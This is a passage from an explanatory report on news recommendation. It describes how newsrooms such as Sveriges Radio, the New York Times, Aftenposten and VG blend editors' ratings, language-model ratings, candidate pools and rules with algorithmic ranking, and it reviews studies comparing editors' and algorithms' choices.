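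The effective weight of editors' ratings can change even if nobody changes the formula. If a new page design doubles every click-through rate, the football transfer scores 0.190, the divorce 0.170 and the ruling 0.111. The bonus is unchanged but no longer lifts the ruling above any other story. For their ratings to keep their influence, editors would need someone to check regularly how often a high rating changes the order.

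### Lifetimes from journalists and from clicks

Software can also estimate lifetimes from click data. Ryu, Ko and Kim (2025), in *Is This News Still Interesting to You?*, measured how long articles in a Norwegian dataset took to collect 90% of their clicks. Sport took about 10 hours on average, and consumer news took more than two weeks. One fixed lifetime for every article covered only 56% of clicks, while a separate lifetime for each topic covered 78%.

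Those figures are a good reason to let the topic set a default lifetime and ask journalists to change it only for exceptions. They are less reliable as a measure of how long news stays relevant. An article gets fewer clicks once it leaves the front page, so its measured lifetime partly depends on how long someone kept it there.

People also keep clicking on articles that are no longer useful to them. *Protecting public interest journalism while personalising the news* (Gartry, 2024) describes a Danish regional publisher whose editors proposed that journalists set each article's lifetime by hand. An article about a traffic accident would expire when the congestion cleared, even if many people were still interested in the crash.

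### Swedish Radio's score

Sveriges Radio, Sweden's public service radio broadcaster, took the idea of editorial ratings further. Its reporters file news as short audio clips, typically one to two minutes long, and an algorithm orders the clips in playlists and on websites. Olle Zachrison, who led the broadcaster's digital news development, set out the criteria in *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society* (2020). An editor rates each clip before publication on three things:

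- magnitude: extraordinary (the story that dominates the day), large, standard or light;
- "SR values": whether the clip covers a neglected place or community, includes the voices of people affected, comes from the scene, conveys strong emotions, tells its story well in sound, or grew out of contact with listeners;
- life span: short, standard or long.

The system combines these into a score that starts to fall as soon as the clip is published. In Zachrison's example, a significant story with strong SR values might begin with 25 points, enough to lead the playlist on a normal day. A couple of hours later, a new but ordinary story would overtake it.

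The rating for SR values covers how reporters made a story as well as what happened. A modest item from a village that the station rarely visits can therefore move closer in the ranking to a bigger story reported by phone. The system also doesn't centre on a forecast of clicks. According to Stockholm University's profile *Torbjörn Rolandsson*, which summarises Rolandsson's 2023 dissertation on the broadcaster, Sveriges Radio uses its editors' classifications to automate its news, whereas most commercial media rely heavily on audience data.

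Rating the stories takes journalists some work. The Reuters Institute's *How Swedish Radio balances AI and journalism without falling for hype* reports that the broadcaster produces 360 news clips a day, or about 11 for each of its 33 newsrooms. In return, editors no longer have to move stories up and down by hand all day, which was a considerable job when the broadcaster had about 40 playlists and websites. The 26 local newsrooms began letting the algorithm order their stories in September 2020.

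Local desks rate their own stories, because they know their audiences and because central rating might favour the big cities. But the broadcaster also wanted a common standard. Zachrison told the Hamburg Media School, in *Fünf Fragen an Olle Zachrison*, that the local stations could not have completely different ideas of what makes a story really important. If one station rates more generously than others, it hardly matters on a local playlist, but that station would get the better places on a playlist that mixes clips from several stations. Checklists behind each rating are supposed to limit this, and editors can change a rating after publication if a story turns out to be bigger than they thought.

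In the system's first months, local desks did not inflate their ratings but rated most items "standard", and Zachrison admitted that getting them to use the whole range had been harder than expected. When ratings are nearly equal and the score doesn't include clicks, the list comes close to showing the newest items first.

The broadcaster later analysed 32,600 clips and found that those with both a high news value and high SR values had 30–40% more listening, Zachrison said in The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* (2024). But the algorithm gives those clips the best positions, so some of the extra listening must come from placement, and the figure does not show how much.

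Zachrison told Gartry that some digital staff saw the system as a "straitjacket", and that some editors got round it by pinning top stories or changing publication times. Under the constructed formula, the surveillance ruling already has the highest news value, so editors can't give it a better rating. But setting its publication time to now raises its score from 0.091 to 0.120 and moves it to the top of the list. This puts the right story first but leaves a false time in the data. It also suggests that the ratings were too limited to express these editors' judgments.

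### How scoring changed the work

*From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), an ethnography of the broadcaster's system covering 2018 to 2023, argues that the largest effects on the organisation came from the categories editors had to fill in, rather than from the computer's sorting. Once a clip could earn points for presence and a sense of place, reporters spent less time at their desks and experimented more with sound.

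Zachrison had reported the same shift in 2020 and was proud of it. The rating comes at the end of production, but it had changed how reporters began their work. He told Gartry that discussion of SR values had to start early, because nobody can add an affected person's voice five minutes before publishing.

The same ratings gave managers a continuous record of the newsroom's work, which, according to the 2026 ethnography, made it easier for them to constantly audit and intervene. *Managing Public Service* (2022) found that managers came to see the data as a kind of capital, useful for learning about the organisation and for standardising how its journalists valued news. These aims emerged only as the project went on. Rolandsson's dissertation adds that managers urged reporters to make playlist items shorter, more to the point and richer in appealing background sound, which blurred the line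 between public service and commercial news. All three works study the same broadcaster over overlapping years, so they are closer to one detailed case than to three separate confirmations.

The newsroom as a whole can now set priorities that the software follows. The people who write the checklist have more influence than before, while the editor on shift has less. Zachrison saw it as an advantage that decisions depended less on "who happens to sit at the desk that day", though the editors who altered publication times presumably disagreed.

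### Ratings from a language model

Rating every article takes staff time, and some collections are too large for editors to rate in full. A European Perspective, a news exchange between public broadcasters, takes in about 2,000 stories a day. In *Public Service Algorithm*, Mel and Noir (2025) tested whether large language models could rate such stories in place of editors.

The team drew 30 articles at random from the exchange, in English translation, and recruited 30 experienced editors, of whom 27 took part. The editors scored the articles on four criteria: in-depth analysis, diversity (stories about under-reported communities), cross-border relevance and a forward-looking approach to problems. Each criterion had five features, worth one point each. Eight language models rated the same articles using longer instructions, which the team had developed from the editors' guides.

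Mel and Noir measured agreement among the editors with an intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1. The version they chose describes how reliable the *average* of many editors' ratings is. At Svenska Dagbladet or Sveriges Radio, the rating that enters the formula usually comes from one person or one desk, so the reliability of a single rating matters more. The last column below roughly estimates it with a standard conversion, assuming that each average combined 20 editors, a number chosen only for illustration.

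| Criterion | Reliability of the average | Implied reliability of one editor |
|---|---|---|
| In-depth analysis | 0.942 | 0.45 |
| Cross-border relevance | 0.891 | 0.29 |
| Diversity | 0.791 | 0.16 |
| Forward-looking | 0.747 | 0.13 |

Agreement below 0.5 is usually considered poor. The editors' raw scores also differed widely, with a strict editor giving an average of 0.18 for diversity and a lenient one giving 3.2. Colleagues in one newsroom, with a shared checklist and daily practice, would probably agree more than editors from different countries who had a single briefing. Still, these results are a good reason to have a second person check the most important ratings.

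Mel and Noir compared the five articles each model rated highest with the editors' five. The two best models, Qwen 72B and Mistral Nemo, each matched four. (The paper gives this as 75%, but four out of five is 80%.) GPT-4o and two versions of Llama matched three, and the other three models matched two. Random picks would match fewer than one on average. Mistral Nemo did much better than Mistral Large, a bigger model from the same company, which suggests that 30 articles are too few to show which model is best. All eight models are now old, and newer ones would probably follow the instructions more closely, but they would still be compared with choices on which the editors themselves disagreed.

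In *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025) used models to find story leads in trade publications and rate their newsworthiness. The models came within one point of the experts' rating up to 92% of the time, but were weaker at finer judgements that required knowledge of a beat. That accuracy is good enough to filter out obvious noise, but it may not be good enough to rank a front page, since a one-point change moved the surveillance ruling from second place to last.

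Whether a model's rating still counts as editorial input depends largely on who wrote the instructions and who can change the rating. In the *Public Service Algorithm* study, senior editors from the broadcasters developed the criteria, and the models had to give reasons that a journalist could read and dispute. The criteria are an editorial contribution, but they are closer to an editorial rule than to a journalist's rating, because the editors' judgement goes into the instructions and the software applies it to every article.

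The wording of those instructions can produce odd scores. An article earns one diversity point for focusing on an ethnic or linguistic minority, another for a disadvantaged age group or disability, and another for a gender or sexual minority. Personal testimony and details of vulnerability earn one point each. An excellent report on a Sami village can therefore get no more than three points out of five unless it also focuses on age, disability, gender or sexuality. The editors worked from the same list, but an experienced editor can see that this result is absurd and ignore it, while a model that follows its instructions well will give the report a three every time.

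A newsroom could let the model propose a rating and ask a journalist to confirm it. This would keep a person responsible for each rating and save time on routine stories. But journalists might accept whatever the model suggests. Sveriges Radio's desks left most items at "standard" even when they had to choose the rating themselves, and a journalist shown a plausible rating has even less reason to change it.

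## Limiting what the software may choose from

A journalist's rating can move an article up or down only if it is on the candidate list. Moderating that list means deciding which articles the recommender may show at all. This control is cruder than a rating, because an article is either on the list or off it, but it is also more robust, because changing the weights in the formula cannot bring back an excluded article.

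### Approving, excluding and removing

Editors can approve each article before the software may use it. They can instead agree on rules that automatically exclude some articles and let in the rest, or let in all articles and remove any that prove unsuitable.

These methods differ most in how they treat an article that no editor has looked at. Advance approval keeps it off the page, which prevents mistakes but also excludes good articles, such as a major story at two in the morning. Exclusion rules let it in unless a rule catches it. Removal depends on someone spotting the problem, and by then readers have seen it too. Aftenposten reaches about 700,000 users a day, according to Holzleitner and colleagues. If they arrived evenly around the clock, about 29,000 would visit during each hour that an unsuitable article stayed at the top.

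Advance approval takes the most work. At the New York Times, spending one minute on each story would take over four hours a day. Newsrooms therefore tend to combine the methods. Aftenposten's editors choose the pool by hand, but internal rules require a minimum number of certain kinds of article, such as opinion pieces, and limit how long articles from some sections may stay in the pool.

### What a protected pool guarantees

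If editors have approved every article in a pool, everything the software shows will have met the newsroom's standard, even when it chooses poorly among them.

This protection doesn't have to cost money. Holzleitner and colleagues cite a large Japanese experiment from 2021 by Iizuka, Seki and Kato, who restricted a news service's personalised recommendations to articles that experts and a set of simple tests had rated high quality. Low-quality articles often attracted many clicks, but fewer people read them to the end. In the study, which was about advertising, the restriction led to higher click-through rates and more sales.

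A pool does not guarantee a balanced page, because the software still decides which of the approved articles to use. Take the example page again, with six positions and eight approved stories, and count the storm warning, the budget vote and the surveillance ruling as hard news. The other five stories can fill only five positions, so at least one hard-news story must appear. In general, the number of hard-news stories that a pool guarantees is:

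guaranteed stories = positions on the page − other stories in the pool

If the result is below zero, the guarantee is zero. To be sure of two hard-news stories, the editors would have to drop one of the softer ones from the pool. In a pool of 30 stories with 11 hard-news items, the other 19 could fill the page three times over, so no hard-news story is guaranteed. Balance is certain only when the pool is barely larger than the page, which leaves the software very little to choose.

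In Aftenposten's experiment, two rankings produced very different selections from an editor-approved pool. On an average day, the ordinary ranking showed its group of subscribers 142 different articles, and the partly personalised ranking showed the other group 245. Oslo news was the third most displayed section under the ordinary ranking but the eighth under the partly personalised one, where politics dropped out of the top ten. These figures exclude articles that editors placed by hand and articles that nobody clicked. Either mix may be defensible, but editors did not determine which one readers got when they approved the pool.

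The newspaper's minimum number of opinion pieces has the same limitation. It guarantees that the pool contains opinion pieces, but the software may still show a reader none. To ensure balance, a newsroom needs either a rule for the finished page, such as two hard-news stories among every reader's first six, or a separate pool for each part of the page.

### How the New York Times fills a module

The Times divides stories into separate pools, and its software ranks them only within a module, so a recipe can't take the lead position from a war report unless editors put both in the same pool. In Nieman Lab, Zhen Yang divides the process into pooling, ranking and finishing, and describes how editors take part in each.

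| Step | What the software does | What editors decide |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Runs a query for eligible stories, if the module uses one | Which stories are eligible, either by hand or through the rules of the query |
| Ranking | Learns which stories engage readers, and adapts to reading history or location | How important each story is, in modules where they rank the pool |
| Finishing | Applies pins, boosts and filters | What to pin or boost, how fast a boost fades, and how often stories change |

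Editors have chosen the pool of stories available to the software since the early experiments. In 2022, editors picked the pool for a module called "In Case You Missed It", and the software hid any story the reader had opened in the past 30 days, according to Digiday's *How publishers are experimenting with more homepage personalization sections*. The New York Times' *Personalization* (2023), a help page for readers, also says that editors help determine which content is eligible.

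Ranking is difficult when a visitor has no reading history or a story is new. AI Loves Data's *Algorithmic Recommendations at The New York Times* reproduces a talk in which a speaker explained that the Times uses no third-party data for recommendations, so it can do little for people whose reading it hasn't recorded. Editors' judgement of importance can fill some of the gap, but Yang did not say how much weight that judgement carries against expected engagement. Where the software infers importance from how long a story stayed in a prominent place, it may also overrate stories that stayed there only because no one replaced them.

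Most of the detail in Yang's account concerns the last step. Home-page editors wanted something less rigid than pinning a story in place, so the team built a boost that starts a story at the top of its module and then moves it down, at a speed the editors choose, until the ordinary ranking takes over. The boost ends without anyone having to remember to stop it.

The filters for stories already read or seen are harder to get right, because a simple count of displays works badly for both frequent and rare visitors. With a limit of three displays, a reader who visits 20 times a week could reach the limit in ten minutes and find the module changing. A reader who visits twice a week could see the same story on Monday and again on Thursday. The Times now counts displays close together as one, and replaces a story after a set period even if the reader hasn't reached the limit. Editors set both intervals,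 partly based on experiments.

Editors also worried that some stories would hardly appear at all, so the team guaranteed each story a minimum number of displays before the algorithm takes over. In a constructed example, one position gets 100,000 displays a day, the pool holds 20 stories with an average click-through rate of 4%, and the algorithm can reach 8% by choosing freely. A minimum of 1,000 displays per story uses up 20,000 displays and lowers the overall rate to 7.2%, which means 10% fewer clicks. A minimum of 3,000 means 30% fewer. The Times sets its minimum jointly with the newsroom and tests the effect. The guaranteed displays also provide data on how readers respond to a new story. But the minimum is the same for a celebrity profile as for an investigation, so it doesn't reflect a story's importance.

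These tools were of limited use until editors could see what the software was doing. Reporters complained that they couldn't tell whether their stories were on the home page, because the filter hid stories they had already read, including their own. The Times built a browser extension that shows every algorithmic module, the eligible stories in each and the versions being tested. Automatic alerts tell editors when a story enters a pool or a headline changes.

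The Times made the algorithm permanent in its features module, near the top right of the web page, in spring 2024. By its own account, editors then had to make a third fewer daily updates, and engagement rose, including with Cooking and with Wirecutter, the product-review site that the Times owns. The Wirecutter result also shows that a pool can serve a company's commercial plans as well as its news judgement.

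Yang's description is now two years old. In the month it appeared, the Times redesigned its app, adding screens for opinion, lifestyle and other sections on either side of the main one, according to Nieman Lab's *The New York Times redesigns its app* (2024). One reason was that a story often appeared on the home screen only once before something else replaced it. The extra screens give stories more room, but each needs its own selection. The team also wanted to test software that would affect editors more, by reordering whole modules based on editorial importance, engagement and personal data. If a module moved down the page, a story pinned at its top would presumably move down with it.

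### Rules that editors and engineers agree on

The best recent evidence on editorial rules comes from interviews that Kareem and colleagues presented in September 2026. They spoke to six people from engineering teams, five from product teams and four data scientists, for 22 to 56 minutes each. The interviewees came from nine organisations: two public broadcasters, two newspapers or magazines, three media groups and two news aggregators. The researchers interviewed no editors, so their evidence on cooperation with newsrooms comes from the technical side.

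One data scientist said the team had developed its rules with the editors. Even the two aggregators had rules based on their organisations' values. At some organisations, staff show editors the recommendations on dashboards or in special review tools, which helps both groups find out whether a rule works. One product manager used a dashboard to prove to colleagues that the system was not doing what they had asked for.

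The simplest such rule is an expiry date for weather stories. It takes an outdated storm warning off the list whatever its score, even if a journalist gave it too long a lifetime. A fixed maximum of 12 hours would remove a warning about a two-day storm before the storm ended, so it would be safer to let the warning expire when the forecast period ends. A report on the damage should not expire with the warning, although both may carry the tag "weather".

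Rules become harder to manage as they multiply. A product manager described one that removes political titles from a module offering people more of what they liked, because the organisation doesn't want to promote a political persuasion. Another team had written a very similar rule differently, though the manager didn't think either version was wrong. If one version looked for the tag "politics" and the other for programmes from the politics department, a documentary about an election could be removed from one team's recommendations but not the other's. An editor who thought the organisation had a single rule on politics would be mistaken.

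Kareem and colleagues recommend that organisations record when each rule takes effect. The record would help editors find out why an article is missing. It would also reveal rules that never exclude anything and rules that exclude far more than anyone intended.

### The synagogue case

Rules for weather are easy to write in advance because everyone knows that forecasts go out of date. The automatic link between the report of arson at a New York synagogue and the item about Holocaust Memorial Day was a different kind of problem. The software had matched similar texts, as its engineers intended, but the data scientist who told the story did not want everything related to Jewish people to lead to the Holocaust.

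Probably no one could have written a rule against this link beforehand. Each article was presumably fine by itself, and an editor could have approved both, but the combination was a problem. A newsroom with 250 stories a day has 31,125 possible pairs among that day's stories alone, which is more than anyone can read. People usually don't realize that a pairing is offensive, or know what a rule should prevent, until they see it.

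Even after the failure, the right rule isn't obvious. Blocking that one pair wouldn't prevent a similar link after the next attack. Banning all links between articles about Jewish people and articles about the Holocaust would keep a survivor's obituary from linking to the history that explains it. A better rule might switch off automatic links under any report of an attack on a religious or ethnic group and let an editor choose the related articles by hand. This rule could also cover future attacks, but only if someone tags the reports correctly, and it would give editors more work on busy news days.

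Kareem and colleagues do not report which rule the organisation adopted, if any, but they find that bugs and odd results, such as a "most read" list topped by yesterday's news, can prompt new rules. The same data scientist said editors often review recommendations before a system goes further, using tools that are very helpful for spotting inappropriate pairings. This review catches some failures before readers see them. But it can only cover a sample, so newsrooms will probably keep writing some rules after something has gone wrong.

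### Rules that software learns from clicks

Software can also propose rules. The research prototype in *Modeling Behavioral Patterns in News Recommendations Using Fuzzy Neural Networks*, from January 2026, derives them from click logs with the help of fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. For two statements with values a and b:

- a AND b = a × b
- a OR b = a + b − a × b
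- NOT a = 1 − a

If "many people have seen this article" has the value 0.8 and "it is short" has 0.5, joining them with AND gives 0.4 and joining them with OR gives 0.9. The model links many such statements in layers and learns a weight for each link. To obtain a readable rule, the researchers delete every link whose weight is below a threshold and write out the rest. A higher threshold gives a shorter rule. In the main version, the rule averaged about 91 logical operators at a threshold of 0.5 and 27 at 0.6, which is still a lot for an editor to take in.

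The researchers tested the full model on clicks from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet and from Microsoft News. The scores below measure how close to the top each method ranked the articles people clicked, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Ekstra Bladet | Microsoft News |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy model | 0.566 | 0.336 |
| Decision tree | 0.484 | 0.353 |
| NRMS, a neural network that can't be read as rules | 0.465 | 0.404 |
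| Random order | 0.412 | 0.286 |

The fuzzy model came first on the Danish data, although other systems have scored up to 0.791 on a different part of the same collection. On the Microsoft data, it did worse than both the neural network and the decision tree. The researchers attribute this partly to that data's lack of detail about articles and readers.

The Danish result probably overstates how well the model would perform in live use. Its inputs included how often people saw and clicked each article, and how long they read it, over the first seven days after publication. A live system wouldn't have this data for an article that is an hour old. The comparison with the decision tree is fair because it had the same inputs, but the comparison with the neural network is less fair.

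The rules themselves are revealing. The paper prints six from the Danish data, and three of them are true of every article, so they exclude nothing. Two more are identical. That leaves two different rules with any effect:

- An article must be less than a day old, unless it belongs to a category called "page9".
- An article must not be between 30 and 60 minutes old.

An editor could use the first rule, which resembles an ordinary expiry rule. Because it would drop the surveillance ruling after 24 hours, the editor might add an exception for court rulings. The second rule makes no journalistic sense and more likely reflects a quirk in the data. Being able to see and delete it is useful, since a neural network might contain a similar quirk that nobody would find. But both rules describe what readers clicked, so an editor who approves them without changes is only confirming readers' habits.

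Editing the rules would not be enough to build a page, because an extracted rule can only separate the articles that pass from those that don't. A newsroom would still need a score to rank the ones that pass. The researchers intend the system to support editors' decisions, not to deliver news automatically. They tested it only on recorded clicks and report no trial in a newsroom, so nobody yet knows whether editors would understand the rules or bother to change them.

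### Relying on another newsroom's selection

A service without journalists can take its pool from a news organisation it trusts. POPROX, a US research platform, has done this since January 2025. It sends subscribers a daily newsletter of Associated Press (AP) stories, personalised for each of them, and lets researchers test recommenders on these readers, who have agreed to take part. Five universities run it with support from the National Science Foundation and AP, according to Clemson University's *Is it possible to get your daily news in a smarter way?*

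The POPROX team relies on AP for editorial standards and adds a layer of personalisation, according to *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025). Subscribers rate their interest in 14 topics on a five-point scale. The software combines these ratings with a forecast based on their clicks, using NRMS, the neural network that did best on the Microsoft data above. POPROX had too few clicks of its own to train the network at first, so the team used Microsoft's.

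The newsletter preserves AP's standards well, because AP's journalists reported and edited every story in it. It preserves much less of AP's judgement about which stories matter most, because the feed that POPROX receives lists the top ten stories in each of several topics, such as US news and sport, but not the day's top stories overall. The newsletter is also a single personalised list with no section for the main news, so the software may leave out an election result if a subscriber has no interest in politics.

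The network also takes only headlines as input, so it does not use the topics and names that AP attaches to its articles. The team has noticed that the system favours certain topics, and suspects an imbalance in the training data. If that is right, Microsoft News readers' past clicks influence which AP stories a POPROX subscriber sees, and AP's editors cannot correct this.

The small pool limits how narrow a newsletter can be. If the day's feed has only four football stories, a newsletter of ten must include at least six about something else, even for the keenest fan. Higley and colleagues expect this to reduce the risk of filter bubbles, though it can't ensure that the other six stories are important.

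Many customers of AP, a news agency, are newsrooms whose editors make their own selection from what it sends. In POPROX, software makes that second selection. The team would like to combine curation and personalisation more fully, but found few published methods for arranging even the common pairing of a "Top News" section and a "For You" section. As a simple start, someone with news experience could choose one AP story a day to send to every subscriber.

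## What comparisons of editors and algorithms have measured

Researchers have compared editors' and algorithms' choices in click logs and live experiments to find out what readers gain and lose when software chooses the stories. Nearly all of this data predates 2025, so it describes older systems. Most newer figures come from publishers themselves.

### VG's click logs from June 2023

Klimashevskaia and colleagues examined a month of logs from VG's front page, covering 272 paywalled articles on softer subjects and more than 50,000 users. The logs recorded whether an editor or the algorithm had placed each article.

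| Measure | Meaning | Editors | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | How unequally the articles share the displays, from 0 (all equal) to nearly 1 (one article gets everything) | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Average popularity | How many clicks the chosen articles received during the month, on a common scale | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Entropy | How evenly the selection covers four topics (higher is more even) | 1.02 | 1.09 |
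| Click-through rate | Clicks divided by displays | 0.02 | 0.03 |

If ten articles share 100 displays, and one gets 91 while the others get one each, the Gini index is 0.81, close to the editors' figure. If one gets 55 and the others get five each, the index is 0.45, close to the algorithm's.

Much of this gap probably comes from personalisation. An editor's pick goes to every visitor, while the algorithm can give different visitors different articles, so the editors' displays would be more concentrated even if both favoured the same kinds of articles. This difference may also affect the popularity figures, which count clicks from the same month. An article that everyone sees has more chances to be clicked, so the editors' picks may have become popular partly because editors picked them.

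The editors' and the algorithm's selections had nearly the same mix of topics. The four topics were consumer affairs, general news, sport and celebrities, and a perfectly even mix would score 1.39 if the researchers used natural logarithms. The researchers also measured how far each selection departed from individual readers' past preferences, where 0 is a perfect match. On topics, the editors scored 0.29 and the algorithm 0.28, so personalisation hardly improved the match. On popularity, the editors matched readers' preferences more closely, scoring 0.31 against the algorithm's 0.39.

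The click-through rates have only two decimals, which is too coarse to support much of a conclusion. Before rounding, rates of 0.02 and 0.03 could have been almost equal, or the algorithm's could have been more than twice as high.

The editors and the algorithm also had different articles to choose from. Editors could pick the most promising ones first, and the algorithm had to choose from the rest. But the algorithm stopped showing an article to readers who had repeatedly ignored it, which raises the click-through rate even if its first choice was no better than the editor's.

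The most serious limit is that the researchers left out hard news, which VG's algorithm was not allowed to choose. The logs don't show how the software would have handled stories such as a budget vote.

### Position bias

Editors' picks may also have had better places on the page. Klimashevskaia and colleagues think this made little difference, because position matters less below the top rows, where the articles they studied appeared. But they did not compare articles in equal positions.

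Researchers call the effect of placement on clicks position bias. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) defines it as the probability that a reader notices an item in position k. A click requires the reader to notice the article and find it relevant:

chance of a click = chance of noticing position k × chance of clicking once noticed

In a common model, the chance that a reader notices position k is proportional to k^(−β), where a larger β means attention falls off faster down the page. With β = 1, readers notice the fourth position a quarter as often as the first.

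Suppose every reader notices the first position and a quarter notice the fourth, and an editor puts the budget vote first and the football transfer fourth. If the click-through rates from the example page (0.03 for the budget vote and 0.09 for the football transfer) apply to readers who notice the stories, the budget vote gets 0.03 clicks per visit and the football transfer gets 0.0225. The budget vote appears more attractive, although readers who notice both are three times as likely to open the football story. Software that learns from raw clicks would rank the budget vote higher, which would bring it still more clicks.

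An engineer can correct for position by dividing each article's click-through rate by the chance that a reader notices its position. But the engineer first has to measure that chance, for instance by randomly swapping articles between positions. A simpler way to compare an editor with an algorithm is to let both fill the same position.

### A randomised test on a German homepage

In *The Editor and the Algorithm*, Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021) compared human editors with an algorithm on a German news site with more than 20 million visitors a month. Their experiment ran from December 2017 to May 2018. The journal Management Science published a revised version of the paper in 2024.

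Each visit randomly showed one of two versions of the homepage, which listed about 80 articles. Editors had ordered all the articles in the first version. The second kept the same top three, but the algorithm could put any of the other articles in fourth position. It estimated which category of article the reader was most likely to click, based on the reader's past clicks and what everyone else was reading at the time. The article it chose typically moved up ten places.

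The result depends on how the average is calculated. Across all visits, the algorithm's picks got 1.1% fewer clicks than the editors'. When the researchers compared visits by the same reader, the algorithm's picks got about 4% more. This second method excludes people who visited only once, who made up about a fifth of the sample and on whom the algorithm had no personal data. Both differences are small in absolute terms. The fourth position got 0.027 clicks per visit, so a 4% gain is about one extra click per thousand visits.

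The editors did better in several situations:

- **New readers.** The editors' picks got more clicks from people with up to three earlier visits. The algorithm moved ahead at around five. By 50 visits its picks got 18.5% more clicks, and further data added little.
- **Outdated data.** From 1 to 6 January 2018, a programming error kept the algorithm from using readers' latest clicks. Its picks then got 11% fewer clicks than the editors'.
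- **Surprising news.** The algorithm lost ground on days with unexpected developments, such as turns in Germany's coalition talks or gold medals at the Winter Olympics. Past clicks are a poor guide to a story nobody expected.

These results suggest using the editor's choice for new visitors and on days with surprising news, and the algorithm's for regular readers. Suppose the editor would get the same number of clicks from each half of all visits, and the algorithm would get 10% more from one half and 10% fewer from the other. Automating every visit would gain nothing over the editor, but using the better method for each visit would gain 5%. In the published version, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) estimated from the data that the best combination could increase clicks by up to 13%, but the experiment did not test such a combination.

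The earlier version also estimated what full automation would earn. A 3.75% increase would bring this site 4.5 million extra clicks a month, worth about $18,270 in advertising, compared with about $7,200 for a data scientist's monthly pay and benefits. The calculation assumes that every position would gain as much as the fourth. This is doubtful because editors had chosen all the articles on the page and kept control of the top three positions.

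The test also scored the editors on clicks, which were only part of what they were aiming for. The site depended on advertising and its editors followed the traffic figures closely, so they did care about clicks. But if an editor put the surveillance ruling fourth because the public ought to know about it, that choice would count as a failure whenever a football story got more clicks.

The algorithm also narrowed what people read. Claussen and colleagues measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists normally use to measure market concentration. They added up the squared percentages of a reader's clicks that went to each category. Someone who splits their clicks evenly between politics and sport scores 50² + 50² = 5,000, and someone who reads only sport scores 10,000. For clicks on the fourth position, the index was 6% higher when the algorithm chose the article. The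 effect grew as people visited more often, and it was stronger for readers whose interests were already narrow.

### Two studies at a Dutch financial daily

*Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (Lu, Dumitrache and Graus, 2020) reports a more favourable result on diversity at Het Financieele Dagblad (FD), a Dutch business newspaper. The study consisted of two tests of the newspaper's recommender, with more than 1,200 readers in all.

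In the first, which ran for a month in the summer of 2019, they compared the top five recommendations for each of 115 readers with the five articles that editors highlighted for everyone. They used several measures:

- *Diversity within a list* is the average difference between each pair of articles. By newspaper section, the editors' lists scored 0.60 and the recommended lists 0.74. Roughly speaking, six of the ten possible pairs in an editor's list came from different sections, compared with seven in a recommended list. The editors' lists had a wider range of authors.
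- *Dynamism* is the share of articles that are new when a list changes. The editors replaced 32% of their list at each update. At those same moments, 16% of the recommended list was new. But the recommender also changed at other times, and counting all its changes, it replaced an average of 42%.
- *Coverage* is the share of the day's articles that appear in a list. The editors' five positions covered 30% of about 70 articles published each day, because the editors changed them often. One reader's recommendations covered only 12%, but those for all readers together covered 77%.

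The higher coverage benefited the newspaper, because more of its articles reached at least one reader. But those five positions gave an individual reader less of the day's news than the editors' list did.

Lu and colleagues also compared what the test readers clicked in July, before they had the recommender, with what they clicked in August. The readers' choices became more diverse by section, topic tag and author, and the share of articles that at least one of them read rose from 76% to 82%. But the texts of the articles they read became slightly more alike. The researchers concluded that the recommender had steered people towards more diverse reading, but the evidence is weak because there was no group without the recommender in August, and the news and people's holidays also changed between the two months.

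The second study was a proper randomised test, although it compared two versions of the recommender and not software with editors. It ran from 25 November to 4 December 2019 with 1,108 long-term readers who had agreed to take part. FD's journalists and developers wanted timely, fresh recommendations, so one version gave newer articles a bonus:

score = 0.5 × predicted interest + 0.5 × freshness

The bonus made the lists change more, as intended, raising dynamism from 0.946 to 0.980. Diversity and surprise also increased slightly. Accuracy did not change significantly in any of the three places where the recommendations appeared. Lu and colleagues measured accuracy with nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the articles people click are nearer the top. The score rose from 0.537 to 0.557 in the front-page box, but fell from 0.547 to 0.534 in a list of articles people might have missed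 and from 0.498 to 0.474 on a separate page of recommendations. A newsroom can reasonably conclude that any loss of accuracy was small, but can't rule one out.

The freshness formula also had an odd property. It used the time between the start of the test and an article's publication:

freshness = 1 − 1 / (1 + log(1 + hours since the test began))

With natural logarithms, an article published 48 hours into the test got 0.796 and one published a day earlier got 0.763, a gap of 0.033. A week later, the gap between two articles published a day apart was 0.003, so the advantage of being new had almost disappeared by the end of the test. A formula based on each article's current age would have kept the advantage constant and might have had a larger effect on dynamism and accuracy.

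### Diverse for whom?

The German and Dutch studies reached conflicting results on diversity partly because they measured different things. For Aftenposten's experiment in the winter of 2023–24, Holzleitner and colleagues used another measure, calculating how evenly the displays and clicks of a whole group of subscribers were spread across sections. Both were spread slightly more evenly when a personal score made up 20% of the ranking. The Gini index fell from 0.650 to 0.615 for displays and from 0.552 to 0.542 for clicks.

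A group's reading can stay just as varied while each member's reading narrows. Suppose two people each read five articles about politics and five about sport. After personalisation, one reads ten about politics and the other reads ten about sport. The group's total is still ten of each, so its Gini index stays at 0, but each person's Herfindahl-Hirschman index has doubled from 5,000 to 10,000. Aftenposten's result is therefore compatible with the narrowing on the German site. An editor worried about filter bubbles needs to measure how varied each person's reading is.

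The Aftenposten test can't show whether software chose better than editors either, because it compared two algorithmic rankings and left out the hand-placed articles.

An older study, *Auditing News Curation Systems* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2019), did compare a hand-picked selection that included hard news with an algorithmic one. It followed the Apple News app in the United States for two months. The Top Stories, which editors chose, came from a more diverse and even mix of outlets than the algorithm's Trending Stories, and included more news about policy and international events. Trending Stories featured more celebrities and entertainment. The researchers found hardly any personalisation in the trending section, so their result applies more to popularity rankings than to systems like the one at FD.

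### What publishers report

Amedia published these company results in its 2026 award entry:

| Tool | Reported rise in click-through rate |
|---|---|
| Stories chosen for the reader's location | 90% |
| Lists of stories popular with similar readers, compared with hand-edited items | 71% |
| Stories that newsrooms boost because they consider them critical | 29% |
| Fully automated front page | 18% |
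| Partly automated front page | 12% |

The company found that simple rules worked better than using AI to predict what each person would like. It groups subscribers by factors such as age, gender and location, and finds the stories that engage each group. It then shows each subscriber the ones they haven't seen, and moves on if they don't click.

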